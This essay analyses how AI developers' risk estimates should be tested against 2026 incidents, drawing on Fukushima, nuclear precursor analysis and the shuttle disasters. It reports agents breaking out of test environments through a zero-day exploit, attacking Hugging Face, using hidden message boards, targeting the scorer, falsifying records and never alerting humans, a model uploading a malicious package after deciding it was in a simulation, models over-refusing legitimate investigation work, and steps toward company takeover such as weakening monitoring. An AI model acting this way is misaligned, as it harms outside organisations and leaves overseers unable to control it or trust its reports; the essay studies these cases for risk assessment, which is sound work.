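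Other industries have shown that much fuller records are possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife are reported to the US aviation regulator, through one main reporting system and at least ten others. But pilots have little reason to hide a bird strike, and it is easier to recognise than misbehaviour by an AI agent.

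Laws that require AI companies to report incidents mostly have thresholds too high to produce such a record. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the Californian and European rules usually apply only after harm has occurred. In California, even the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The theft in the Metaculus question might therefore never enter an official record.

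This may be changing. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). The White House's AI task force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and put an official in charge of designing the disclosure process.

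Better reporting will make incident counts harder to compare for a while. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) separates three things that a raw count combines: how much people use AI, how often each use does harm, and how likely people are to notice and report the harm. If use triples and the share of harms reported doubles, the count will rise sixfold even though each use is as safe as before. An assessor who had correctly predicted that the risk per use would not change would appear badly wrong.

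The count also depends on how hard a developer looks for its own failures, so Anthropic's searches of its old records would have worsened the score of anyone who had predicted few intrusions. A forecast can be scored fairly only if it specifies what the event is, who will look for it, and how thoroughly.

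## Whether the incident was the event the estimate was about

All four views assume that people can tell whether an incident falls under an estimate. Someone who gives a dam a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting this year has not made a mistake if it leaks. But if the dam bursts, its owner may say the estimate assumed normal rainfall or a working spillway. Such replies can be fair or evasive, and AI developers gave several like them in 2026.

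### How an incident can fall outside an estimate

The most obvious mismatch between the 2026 incidents and the estimates was severity. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophes, and neither its own intrusions nor the attack on Hugging Face came close to one, so they could not directly contradict a rating of "very low". Even an event of the right kind might be hard to recognise, because the misalignment ratings concern actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. If a model spoiled some safety research in 2026 and this led to a disaster in 2029, nobody in 2026 could have counted the spoiled research against the estimate.

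The incident may also involve a model that the estimate didn't cover. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's deployed models at "very low, but not fully negligible" as of summer 2025. The full text (Anthropic, 2025) specified that this estimate covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 but not Claude Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. The January 2026 intrusion, which Anthropic found later, involved a model that the pilot report did not cover, and it happened before the February report came out.

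In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI writes that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never intended to release. An estimate for released products would not apply to that prototype. A company's most capable model is often one it hasn't released. Anthropic's August estimate covered such a model, Model 2, which Axios reports the company does not plan to release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) recommends assessing a whole company at regular intervals. For misalignment, METR considers this much more promising than assessing one model when it goes public.

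Safeguards can differ too. OpenAI and Anthropic had both switched off some of the protections around their public models to measure what the models could do. An estimate that assumes those protections doesn't apply to a test without them. Safeguards can also be missing outside tests. Anthropic acknowledged in August that partners with access to Claude Mythos 5 use it without cyber safeguards.

Estimates also go out of date. Anthropic's August report describes the situation on July 15, a month before its publication. thezvi remarks that a month's gap would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems like quite a while. Anthropic's intrusions and the attack on Hugging Face all happened before July 15, but the companies disclosed them after that date. Anthropic could have excluded the disclosures as too recent, but to its credit it raised its rating because of them.

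### What readers take the words to mean

When an estimate is expressed in words, people can argue after an event about what probability the estimate meant, as well as what it covered. In March 1951 an American intelligence board wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year was "a serious possibility". A few days later a State Department official asked Sherman Kent, a member of the board, what odds the board meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that his own figure was about 65%, and that the official had assumed something much lower. Kent then asked the other members, who had all agreed to the sentence, and their figures ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

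No attack came. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, the member who meant 80% by the sentence would have scored 0.64, and the member who meant 20% by the same sentence would have scored 0.04.

Kent proposed a table that gave each phrase a range of probabilities. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take about 5. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted, and one accused him of trying to give language a bogus precision. The agencies never adopted the table as a common vocabulary while Kent worked there.

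The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) adopted a table that defines the probability words in its reports. "Unlikely" means a probability below 33%, "very unlikely" below 10%, and "exceptionally unlikely" below 1%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to read sentences from an IPCC report and give the probabilities they thought the authors intended. Their answers differed significantly from the table, even when they had it in front of them.

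Smithson, Budescu and colleagues (2011), in *Never Say "Not"*, reanalysed the answers of the 223 participants. Without the table, people's average best guess for "very unlikely" was about 35%. With the table it was 31%, and when each sentence included a narrow numerical range it was about 22%, more than twice the IPCC's upper limit of 10%. People were closer on "very likely", with an average of 81% when the IPCC meant more than 90%. Some of the "very unlikely" sentences contained double negatives, such as that heat waves are very unlikely *not* to become more frequent, and this may have caused much of the confusion.

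A later study, Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, suggests that those sentences weren't the only problem. It collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages and found that people in all 25 samples took the terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the range beside the term in every sentence helped in all the samples. Budescu recommends always printing the range, and letting IPCC authors give a narrower one when their evidence supports it.

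Nobody in these studies was reading about AI, and the specialists who read risk reports may do better than the public. But the members of Kent's board were specialists, and they disagreed about what their own sentence meant. The existing tables are also too coarse at the low end for AI estimates. Kent's lowest range above impossibility is 2% to 12%, and the IPCC's is anything below 1%. On the IPCC's scale, a 1 in 200 chance of catastrophe and a one in a million chance are both "exceptionally unlikely", though the difference between them matters a great deal.

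### What "very low" and "low" could mean in a year

Anthropic has not published a yearly figure for either word. It can't mean the IPCC's limit for "very unlikely", since a 10% risk every year would give a 65% chance of catastrophe within ten years, but it could mean many smaller numbers. The table gives three invented readings and assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year.

| If "very low" means | and "low" means | Chance of a catastrophe within ten years at "low" | Years without one needed to favour "very low" over "low" by 10 to 1 |
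|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 20 | 40% | 56 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 254 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | About 25,600 |

On any of these readings, years without a catastrophe will be almost no evidence about whether Anthropic was right to change its rating in August. A catastrophe would be 5 or 10 times as likely under "low" as under "very low", but after one happened, people would be more interested in whether both probabilities had been far too small.

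How strongly a catastrophe would count against an estimate of "very low" depends on what probability the phrase meant. If it meant 1 in 100, the catastrophe would favor a rival estimate of 1 in 10 by a factor of 10. If it meant 1 in 100,000, the factor would be 10,000. If the company never gave a number, it could say afterwards that it had meant 1 in 100, and its critics could say it had meant 1 in 100,000.

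Describing risk in words can also hide changes between estimates. Anthropic described sabotage risk in almost the same words in October 2025 and February 2026, although the second report covered more capable models. In April it still called the risk "very low", but higher than before. If the risk had doubled each time, the main words could have stayed the same.

METR's findings about rogue deployments don't include probabilities either, but they indicate what kind of event would contradict them, such as agents hiding a deployment of "significant scale" while the company was actively investigating. People could still argue about what counts as significant.

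### Downer's four defences

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. A common estimate before then was one severe accident every 100,000 years for each reactor. Downer (2014), in *Disowning Fukushima*, concedes that the accident could have been bad luck, but thinks Japan would have had to be incredibly unlucky. Downer also thinks the accident should lower confidence even in an assessment that happened to be correct. Officials and commentators, Downer found, mostly protected the credibility of nuclear risk assessment with four arguments other than bad luck, all of which reappeared in some form in 2026.

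Engineers design a plant to withstand a specified set of conditions, called its design basis. Choosing those conditions is part of assessing the risk, so the tsunami that exceeded Fukushima's design basis showed that the assessment was wrong. The interpretive defence is that the assessment did not fail, because the wave was larger than the plant was designed to withstand. The American Nuclear Society said that, given the scale of the disaster, the plant "could actually be considered a 'success'". Downer accepts that this defence clears many of the people who built the plant to its specifications.

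The dispute over OpenAI's "critical" threshold is also about interpretation. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, OpenAI's safety framework calls a model critical if it can, without human help, build working zero-day exploits of every severity against "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified strong enough safeguards. Safety experts took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that a model had reached this level, because the agents had found and used a zero-day exploit. OpenAI did not answer Platformer's question about this, and told Fortune it was conducting a thorough review.

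On a strict reading, the threshold requires more than the attack showed. The agents broke into a few systems, and it isn't clear that any of them was a hardened critical system, let alone that many were. But one attack can't show that the model was below the threshold either. Finding out would have required testing it safely on more systems, and OpenAI has since deactivated it. Being only a prototype wouldn't exempt the model from OpenAI's promise, which was about developing a critical model, not releasing one.

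Casar (2026), the member of Congress who questioned Anthropic about its intrusions, notes that OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. That is fairly close to what the promise required, although OpenAI had not called any model critical.

The relevance defence is that one failed assessment tells us little about others. After 2011, people said that Fukushima was an old plant, or that Japan regulated its plants badly. Downer replies that 23 American plants still used the same type of reactor, and that experts had made similar claims before. Three years before the Chernobyl disaster, a senior international safety official called a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island "practically impossible" in a reactor of Chernobyl's design.

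OpenAI stresses that its tests did not reflect the conditions in which the public uses its models. Anthropic pointed out that OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment, whereas Claude had used an open connection. These are real differences, and an unusually persistent prototype may well behave worse than a typical model. But by September the two companies had disclosed intrusions involving six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and it's hard to dismiss all six as exceptions.

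The compliance defence is that the assessment would have been right if people had followed the rules. Several inquiries blamed Fukushima on errors and misconduct by its operator and regulators. Downer agrees that these contributed, but people everywhere sometimes break rules, so an assessment should allow for it as it allows for earthquakes. This matters most when the stated risk is tiny. Suppose a plant has a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 if everyone follows the rules. In 1 year out of 100 someone breaks them badly, and the risk that year is 1 in 200. The overall risk is then

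0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.01 × 0.005 ≈ 0.00006

or about six times the official figure.

In the Lawfare article *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) makes a version of this argument about the AI incidents. Thallam blames badly built test environments rather than models outsmarting the people in charge of them, and thinks years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented the failures. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) made a similar argument in July, calling the intrusions "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools.

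Operational error explains much of what happened with Claude. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, and the intrusions would not have happened if anyone had checked the connection. Operational error explains OpenAI's case less well, since those agents got past a barrier by exploiting a previously unknown flaw. It also doesn't explain everything Claude did. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that uploading a malicious software package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation and uploaded the package, which reached 15 real systems. By the end of August, Anthropic no longer thought the problems were only operational.

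The redemption defence is that the assessment was flawed but experts have since fixed it. After Fukushima, the European Union reassessed all its nuclear plants and American regulators began to take more account of flooding. Downer thinks that such reviews improve assessments but that nobody can tell by how much, because reviewers can't know which errors they have missed.

Among many changes in August, Anthropic built a filter that stops a model when it tries to escape a test environment, and asked its partners to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed. These changes address what went wrong. But Anthropic had begun another large security effort in April and reassigned about 150 product engineers to it. It later wrote, "What this work missed was evaluations", and at least one of the intrusions happened in June, while the effort was under way or just after it. Like the April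 effort, the August changes probably missed something.

In a later paper, Downer suggests that it is often better to temper accusations of deception by recognising how ambiguous complex claims are. That seems right for 2026 as well. People at OpenAI and Anthropic could sincerely believe all these defences, which is a reason to look for ways to check them.

### Whether the safeguards would have worked

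Anthropic's most specific defence was that the safeguards on its generally available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified". Casar replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this while it withheld the logs. Anthropic had said it was withholding most of them to protect the organisations its models had broken into.

The claim is plausible, because Anthropic designed these filters to block activities such as writing malware, which Claude did in one of the incidents. It also seems easy to test. An outside evaluator such as METR could run the transcripts through the filters and publish how many were blocked and how early, without identifying the victims. Even if the filters did well, some doubt would remain, because a blocked model might have tried something else.

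Even if the claim is true, it is mainly reassuring about ordinary customers. Anthropic's misalignment ratings also covered models it used internally, and the partners who use Claude Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards don't have this protection. OpenAI made a weaker claim, that its production systems would have *detected* the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. Detection only helps if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had already looked into one alert in June and let the tests continue.

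### Telling a limit from an excuse

A reader can ask whether the assessor stated the condition limiting the estimate before the incident, and then acted on it. Acting on it means checking the safeguard if the estimate assumes one is running, or, if the estimate excludes some danger, treating that danger as unassessed and preparing for it.

The Fukushima plant was poorly prepared for the tsunami. Its design basis was already on record, but its emergency plans did not mention cooling the reactors with seawater, and workers had to borrow torches from nearby homes to read the gauges. The operator had acted as if a wave larger than the design basis would not happen, although its assessment had only left such a wave out.

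| Limiting condition | Stated before the event? | Did the assessor act as if it held? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ratings are for catastrophes only | Yes | Yes. It still treated smaller incidents as evidence and raised a rating |
| METR's May findings apply to February and March | Yes | Yes. It warned that they would change within months |
| People without biological filters are vetted | Yes, in February | No. Anthropic left much of the vetting to outside vendors and overlooked the contractors |
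| Cybersecurity tests have no internet access | Yes, in the instructions to Claude | No. Anthropic relied largely on one layer of defence and did not verify it |
| OpenAI's prototype was not a product | Not in its promise about critical models | Partly. It tried to isolate the agents but resumed testing after warnings |

A condition that passes on both counts is a good reason not to treat the incident as evidence against the estimate. It doesn't make the estimate right, and someone still has to assess whatever the condition excluded. An estimate that covers only released models, with every safeguard working, on a date last month, could be accurate and still not help a company decide whether to test its next prototype.

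### What an estimate has to state in advance

Thallam writes that an engineer's claim that a new model is a remarkable threat is "neither refutable nor provable beforehand". This is true of many claims that a model is safe, too, but it is partly the fault of how people write them. To be open to refutation, an estimate should specify:

- the harm, with examples of events that would and would not count
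- the models, including whether prototypes and outside partners' tests are covered
- the safeguards it assumes, and how often someone checks them
- the dates it covers, and what would make it expire early, such as a much more capable model
- a number, a range or an upper limit, and whether it is per year, per model or per company
- who will decide whether the event happened, and which records they will see

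For example, a developer could write that there is less than a 2% chance that any model it runs or lends to testers will gain unauthorised access to another organisation's computers between January and June 2027. It could also specify that METR will judge this from the complete logs. If an intrusion happened, the developer could not claim that the estimate excluded it because the model was a prototype or its safeguards were off. A critic who had bet on an intrusion at 2% odds would have received 50 times their stake.

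Many people prefer words such as "low" because an exact figure can suggest more precision than the evidence supports, but an upper limit largely avoids this problem. A developer might protect itself by setting the limit so high that hardly anything could contradict it. Readers would at least see that a limit of 50% offered little reassurance, which they couldn't judge from the word "low".

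## What a lesser incident says about the risk of a catastrophe

None of the AI incidents of 2026 was a catastrophe, so they are only indirect evidence about developers' published risk estimates. People who mostly agreed on the facts of the Hugging Face attack still disagreed about whether it was a reason to worry more about a catastrophe.

### Three readings of the Hugging Face attack

In the Marginal Revolution post *The optimal Bayesian update?*, the economist Tyler Cowen listed three ways the attack could change how much people worry. They could worry more because it came sooner than they expected and was more dramatic. They could worry less because a Chinese model seemed to have defended Hugging Face well, and less again because, as far as anyone could tell, the attack harmed nobody. Cowen thought the net effect was "indeterminate" and that few people were paying attention to the two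 reassuring points.

Alexander rejected both points in Astral Codex Ten. He wrote that the agents achieved all their goals, and that Hugging Face used the Chinese model only afterwards, to work out what had happened from the records. He compared the point about harm to deciding that a cancer isn't serious because its first symptom is a mild cough, or that a hurricane is weak because its outermost cloud brings light rain. Once we know a danger is real, its first example is usually not the best evidence of how bad it can get.

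Hugging Face deserves some credit for helping to end the attack. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, the company locked the last agents out on July 13. But most of the agents had stopped the day before for unknown reasons, so its defences weren't the main thing that kept the attack small.

Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, became more worried after seeing the transcripts. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* lists five things Cotra had not expected: the number of agents, their several message boards, their interest in the scorer instead of the answers, their sacrifices for one another, and their falsified records. Compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier, the attack felt to Cotra "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the kind of takeover Cotra was describing, agents first take over the AI company.

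How far the agents got isn't enough to work out the probability of a takeover. Suppose a takeover has seven steps and the agents completed four. If each of the other three has a 1 in 2 chance of succeeding, the chance of finishing is 1 in 8. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is one in a million. Cotra described some of the remaining steps. Agents would set up a hidden deployment inside the company, bring newer models into it, weaken the monitoring, and eventually control how the company develops AI. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first of these within about six months, but gave no probabilities for the others.

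Tomás Pueyo (2026), in *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, listed more reasons for concern than for reassurance. The agents went to extreme lengths for a narrow goal, and OpenAI took days to notice. The models Hugging Face tried first refused to help investigate because their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack. One reassurance was that the first such attack came from one of a few closely watched companies, not from criminals using freely available models, as many people had expected. Yet Pueyo's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone had "probably shrunk", mainly because "it looks like we're finally reacting", a reference to the open letter on pacing AI development. Alexander reported that the same letter had raised the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate of humanity's chance of survival by a few percentage points.

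Cotra and Pueyo could both be right. An attack can show that AI systems are more dangerous than people thought and also make governments and companies more careful, so the risk if nobody reacts goes up while the overall risk goes down. But Pueyo's change of mind depends on the reaction lasting, and anyone who had expected a frightening incident to cause such a reaction should already have included it in their estimate.

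### How nuclear regulators measure a near miss

A precursor is a lesser event that completes part of the sequence leading to a catastrophe. After Three Mile Island, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to find precursors in the operating records of American reactors and work out how close each one came to damaging a core. The commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) explains the method.

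Analysts start with a risk model of the plant, built from event trees and fault trees. They treat the failures that happened as certain and calculate the chance that enough further failures would have followed to damage the core. A safeguard that worked keeps its usual probability of failing, because it might not have worked on another day, so the harmless ending doesn't lower the calculated risk.

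The plant in the earlier example loses its main cooling about once a year and has two backup pumps, each of which fails 1 time in 100. Suppose the cooling stops and one pump fails, but the other works. Given those two failures, the chance of core damage was 1 in 100. Suppose instead that inspectors find that one pump had been broken for a month when it wasn't needed. The chance of losing the main cooling in that month was about 1 in 12, so the broken pump added about 1/12 × 1/100, or roughly 1 in 1,200, to the risk of core damage.

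The NRC calls an event a precursor if the result is at least 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it is at least 1 in 1,000. It drops about 85% of plant reports at the first screening, and in recent years it has fully reviewed about 100 to 200 a year.

In early 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found cracked nozzles and serious corrosion in the lid of the reactor vessel. No accident had begun. The NRC's analysts considered this damage together with faults found at other times. Debris could have clogged the sump that supplies recirculated cooling water, and the high-pressure pumps might have deteriorated while recirculating it. The analysts estimated that these conditions together had added 6 × 10⁻³, or about 1 in 170, to the chance of core damage. The estimate for a 1985 event at the same plant was even higher, at 1 in 100.

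From June 1985 to 2002, the NRC identified seven significant precursors, whose probabilities of core damage add up to 0.031. If those figures are right, there was about a 97% chance that none would end in core damage, and none did. If the true probabilities were all ten times higher, the chance would still have been about 73%. The absence of core damage is therefore only slight evidence about how dangerous the events were.

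An analyst who applied this method to the Hugging Face attack would take as given that the agents got out and that OpenAI noticed late, and would then estimate the chance that the remaining steps to a catastrophe would follow. This is much harder for AI than for reactors. The NRC has a separate risk model for each plant and decades of data on how often parts fail. Even so, most of its models leave out fires and floods inside the plant, and analysts must judge those separately. Nobody has a comparable model of an AI company, and some of the remaining steps have never happened anywhere.

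### An illustrative estimate for AI

Rough numbers can still show which facts about an incident matter most. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires agents to escape a company's control, the company to detect the escape late, and the escape then to cause a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes a year is

escapes per year × chance of late detection × chance of catastrophe given both

When the answer is small, it is nearly the same as the yearly probability of a catastrophe. All the numbers that follow are invented.

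An assessor can describe uncertainty about each factor as if it came from a small record of past experience. For the yearly rate of escapes, the assessor uses a Gamma(0.5, 5) distribution, which is like having seen half an escape in five years. The distribution for late detection is Beta(1, 9), like having seen one late detection and nine prompt ones. The distribution for catastrophe is Beta(0.1, 9.9), like having seen a tenth of a catastrophe in ten escapes that the company detected late. The average of a Gamma distribution is its first number divided by its second, and the average of a Beta distribution is its first number divided by the sum of the two.

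Then, within six months, one escape occurs. The company detects it late, but it does no harm. The assessor updates by adding the new experience to each record.

| Factor | Average before | Average after | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes per year | 0.5/5 = 0.1 | 1.5/5.5 ≈ 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Chance of late detection | 1/10 = 0.1 | 2/11 ≈ 0.18 | 1.8 |
| Chance of catastrophe given both | 0.1/10 = 0.01 | 0.1/11 ≈ 0.0091 | 0.91 |
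| Product | 0.0001 | 0.00045 | 4.5 |

If the three factors are independent, the assessor can update each one separately and multiply the averages, which raises the estimate from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 2,200. The harmless ending lowers one factor, as Cowen thought it should, but only by about 9%. A harmless ending was very likely even if escapes are dangerous, whereas an escape and a late detection were both fairly surprising.

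A second assessor agrees with the first about the other factors but already expected about one escape a year, with a Gamma(5, 5) prior, and so starts with a product of 0.001. One escape happens in half a year, and the company detects it promptly. The escape rate rises from 1 to 6/5.5, or about 1.09, and the chance of late detection falls from 0.1 to 1/11, or about 0.091. The third factor stays at 0.01 because it concerns only escapes that go undetected for some time. The new product is about 0.00099, almost unchanged.

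The second assessor is in the position Alexander described when he called the Hugging Face attack "priced in". But if the company had detected the same escape late, this assessor's product would have risen to about 0.0018, even though the escape was harmless. Someone who fully expects AI agents to escape can still learn from how long a company takes to notice.

A harmless ending is much more reassuring to a pessimist. Suppose a third assessor also expects one escape a year, thinks 90% of escapes go undetected for some time (Beta(9, 1)), and treats every chance of catastrophe from 0 to 1 as equally likely. This assessor expects 1 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 catastrophes a year. After a late-detected but harmless escape, the estimate falls to about 0.33. Cowen's argument about harm would be a good reply to this assessor, who would find an escape without a catastrophe quite surprising. Few people held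 such an extreme view in July 2026.

A lesser incident is better evidence of how much an estimate should change than of what the estimate should be. If the first assessor had put the chance of catastrophe from an undetected escape at one in a million instead of 1 in 100, with the same weight of experience behind it, the product would still have risen 4.5 times, from one in 100 million to about one in 22 million. Two people who disagree enormously about whether AI could cause a catastrophe can therefore agree that the attack should multiply their estimates by about the same amount.

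The number of escapes matters too. 80,000 Hours reports that in September, outside researchers published evidence that OpenAI agents had used an obscure German wiki as a message board in May and June, and that OpenAI confirmed an earlier attack on the software service RubyGems. If the first assessor counts three harmless escapes that were detected late in the half-year, instead of one, the product rises to about 0.0015, or 15 times its original value. The assessor should also consider how many escapes remain undetected.

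### What changes if the factors are connected

Multiplying the three averages works only if learning about one factor wouldn't change our estimates of the others. That is doubtful for AI, because a more capable model may be better at escaping, better at hiding and more dangerous once it is out. A careless company may also have both weak barriers and weak monitoring.

Suppose 90% of companies are careful and 10% are careless, and an assessor doesn't know which kind this company is.

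| | Careful company | Careless company | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes per year | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Chance of late detection | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| Chance of catastrophe given both | 0.005 | 0.055 | 0.01 |

These averages are the same as the first assessor's, but the expected number of catastrophes is now about 0.0017 a year instead of 0.0001. Almost all of it comes from the careless companies, where all three factors are high at once.

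After one harmless escape in half a year, detected late, the chance that the company is careless rises from 10% to about 91%. The expected number of catastrophes rises about ninefold, to 0.015 a year. The chance that the next undetected escape would be catastrophic also rises, from 1% to about 5%. The escape and its late detection are strong enough evidence of carelessness to outweigh the reassurance from the harmless outcome, so on these numbers Cowen's third update is in the wrong direction.

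The Hugging Face attack provides some evidence of connections like these. The agents left stolen keys in a shared cache, and 80,000 Hours reports that agents in a separate test later found the keys and used them to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's computer clusters, so the first escape made the second easier. Platformer also reports that METR found only three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered alerting a human, and the agent did not do so in any of them. A company that hoped at least one of 1,200 agents would raise the alarm could not treat them as 1,200 independent chances.

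The NRC looks for the same problem in reactors. If a tenth of each backup pump's failures have a cause that makes both pumps fail, learning that one pump has failed raises the chance that the other has failed from 1 in 100 to about 11 in 100. The NRC also checks whether faults overlapped in time. In one example, a test shows that an emergency generator had been broken for up to a month, and the plant's other generator was down for maintenance for five days of that month. Analysts have to assess those five days separately because the plant had neither generator.

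Connections can also reduce the risk. An escape involving hundreds of agents may be more dangerous than one involving a single agent, but it is also easier to detect. A company that has just been embarrassed will probably improve its monitoring, and this arithmetic does not account for that improvement.

### Why people find near misses reassuring

People often draw the opposite lesson from a near miss. Because no disaster happened, they conclude that the danger is smaller than they thought.

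Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argued that people and organisations judge near misses as successes and so feel safer. They distinguished this feeling from the risk people would calculate from the data. In one experiment, all participants received failure data, but only some also read about a past near miss. Any difference between the groups' choices would then come from the near miss and not from a different understanding of the data. They expected the near-miss group to take more risks.

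In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told people about a hurricane threat. Those who also heard about an earlier near miss without bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who heard nothing about the past or those who heard about a near miss with obvious damage. The harmless near miss made people more optimistic in general, but it didn't change their willingness to take risks.

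Some of this reassurance can be reasonable. If you don't know how often storms destroy houses in your town, a storm that misses is weak evidence that they rarely do. In the illustrative AI estimate, the good outcome lowered one factor by about 9%. But it is a mistake to count the good outcome and forget that the storm, or the escape, was itself evidence of danger.

*How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur take more risks, while those who see it as a disaster that almost happened take more precautions. Cowen and Cotra interpreted the Hugging Face attack in roughly these two ways.

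It is less clear how strong the effect is outside experiments. In 1996, many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which then struck North Carolina instead. A study described by PreventionWeb looked for a "cry wolf" effect when Hurricane Fran threatened later that year and found no evidence of one. The unnecessary evacuations had only a minor effect on what people did the second time. Families deciding whether to leave home may behave differently from engineers who see the same fault every few months and have a schedule to keep.

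### O-rings and foam

NASA lost two shuttles after years of that kind of experience. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was not supposed to reach them. When gas eroded some of the rings on early flights, engineers decided the design could tolerate the damage. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), people at NASA then stopped seeing further erosion as a sign of danger and took it as evidence that the joints were behaving as predicted.

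In January 1985, a shuttle launched after three unusually cold nights on the pad. Hot gas eroded a primary O-ring in a booster joint and reached the backup ring. The joint had nearly failed, but the backup was undamaged and engineers thought such cold was unlikely to return, so collecting data on the effect of temperature remained a low priority. A year later, Challenger launched on a cold morning and a booster joint failed.

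The other fault was in the insulating foam on the shuttle's external fuel tank. The original design rules prohibited the tank from shedding debris that could endanger the shuttle, but debris damaged the shuttle on every flight. After the first flight, in 1981, workers had to replace more than 300 heat-resistant tiles. Some of the largest pieces of foam came from a ramp near one of the struts that held the shuttle to the tank. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had broken off this ramp on seven of the 72 flights with pictures good enough to tell, or about 10%.

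The sixth of these events, in October 2002, damaged one of the boosters. NASA's managers had classified every earlier case they knew of as an anomaly that someone had to resolve before the next flight, but they declined to do so this time. They asked for a report on the cause, but let its deadline slip until after the next two flights. On the second of those flights, in January 2003, foam from the same ramp struck Columbia's wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way home, and all seven crew members died.

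The six earlier events were poor evidence that the foam was safe. Suppose someone thought the chance of losing the shuttle each time the ramp shed foam was equally likely to be 1 in 7 or 1 in 100. Six harmless events would have a 40% chance if the risk were 1 in 7 and a 94% chance if it were 1 in 100, so after seeing them this person should still give the 1 in 7 figure a probability of about 30%. They should then put the chance that the next piece would destroy the shuttle at about 5%, which is about 1 in 200 per flight if the ramp shed foam on a tenth of flights. NASA had even less reason for confidence, because it had noticed only four of the six events. The Board found the other two after the accident by ordering a search of old pictures.

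The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whom the Columbia Accident Investigation Board invited to testify, had studied Challenger and called this process the normalisation of deviance. People gradually start treating departures from the design as normal because nothing terrible follows. In the three-factor estimate, NASA kept lowering the harm it expected from each strike, and it took the strikes themselves for granted although the design was based on there being none.

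The Board also said it was unfair to judge the people involved by hindsight. NASA's engineers and managers looked at each incident separately, often with several trouble-free flights in between, and most of them didn't believe they were taking a serious risk. Feynman had compared the launches to Russian roulette, but someone playing Russian roulette knows they may be about to die. The engineers' and managers' lack of awareness makes the problem harder to prevent, because careful people can reach the same mistaken conclusion through a series of small decisions.

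AI developers are in a similar position with cheating on tests. Anthropic's system cards had described motivated reasoning and harmful narrow pursuit of a task before these faults led to intrusions, and METR reports that OpenAI's agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. Each earlier case could seem minor because it had done no serious harm. A developer can avoid dismissing such cases by writing down the frequency and severity it expects for each fault, and treating anything worse as a reason to stop, even if nobody is hurt.

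### When a near miss does show resilience

Tinsley and her colleagues call a near miss "resilient" if good prevention stopped the accident and "vulnerable" if luck did, according to an article from AIHA, an association of workplace-health specialists. The article adds that these are mostly ways of seeing an event, and that the same event can often be seen either way. To tell which view is right, investigators have to find out what stopped the accident and whether it would do so again.

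The NRC makes a similar distinction. Since 1988, its thresholds for precursors have excluded unexpected reactor shutdowns in which all the safety equipment worked, because these carry relatively little risk. A shutdown in which a backup generator failed could still count as a precursor, even if it did no more harm.

| Event in 2026 | What limited it | Evidence of resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the agents attacking Hugging Face | They stopped on July 12 for unknown reasons | None |
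| The remaining agents | Hugging Face locked them out on July 13 | Some, but they had already been inside for about two days |
| Agents inside OpenAI's own systems | An alarm went off on July 19 | Some, but the agents already had administrator access |
| Anthropic's missing biological filters | Apparently nobody seriously misused the gap | None, because both the filters and the logging were off |
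| Contractors' access to Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of learning about it | Good for the response, but an outsider had to report the problem |

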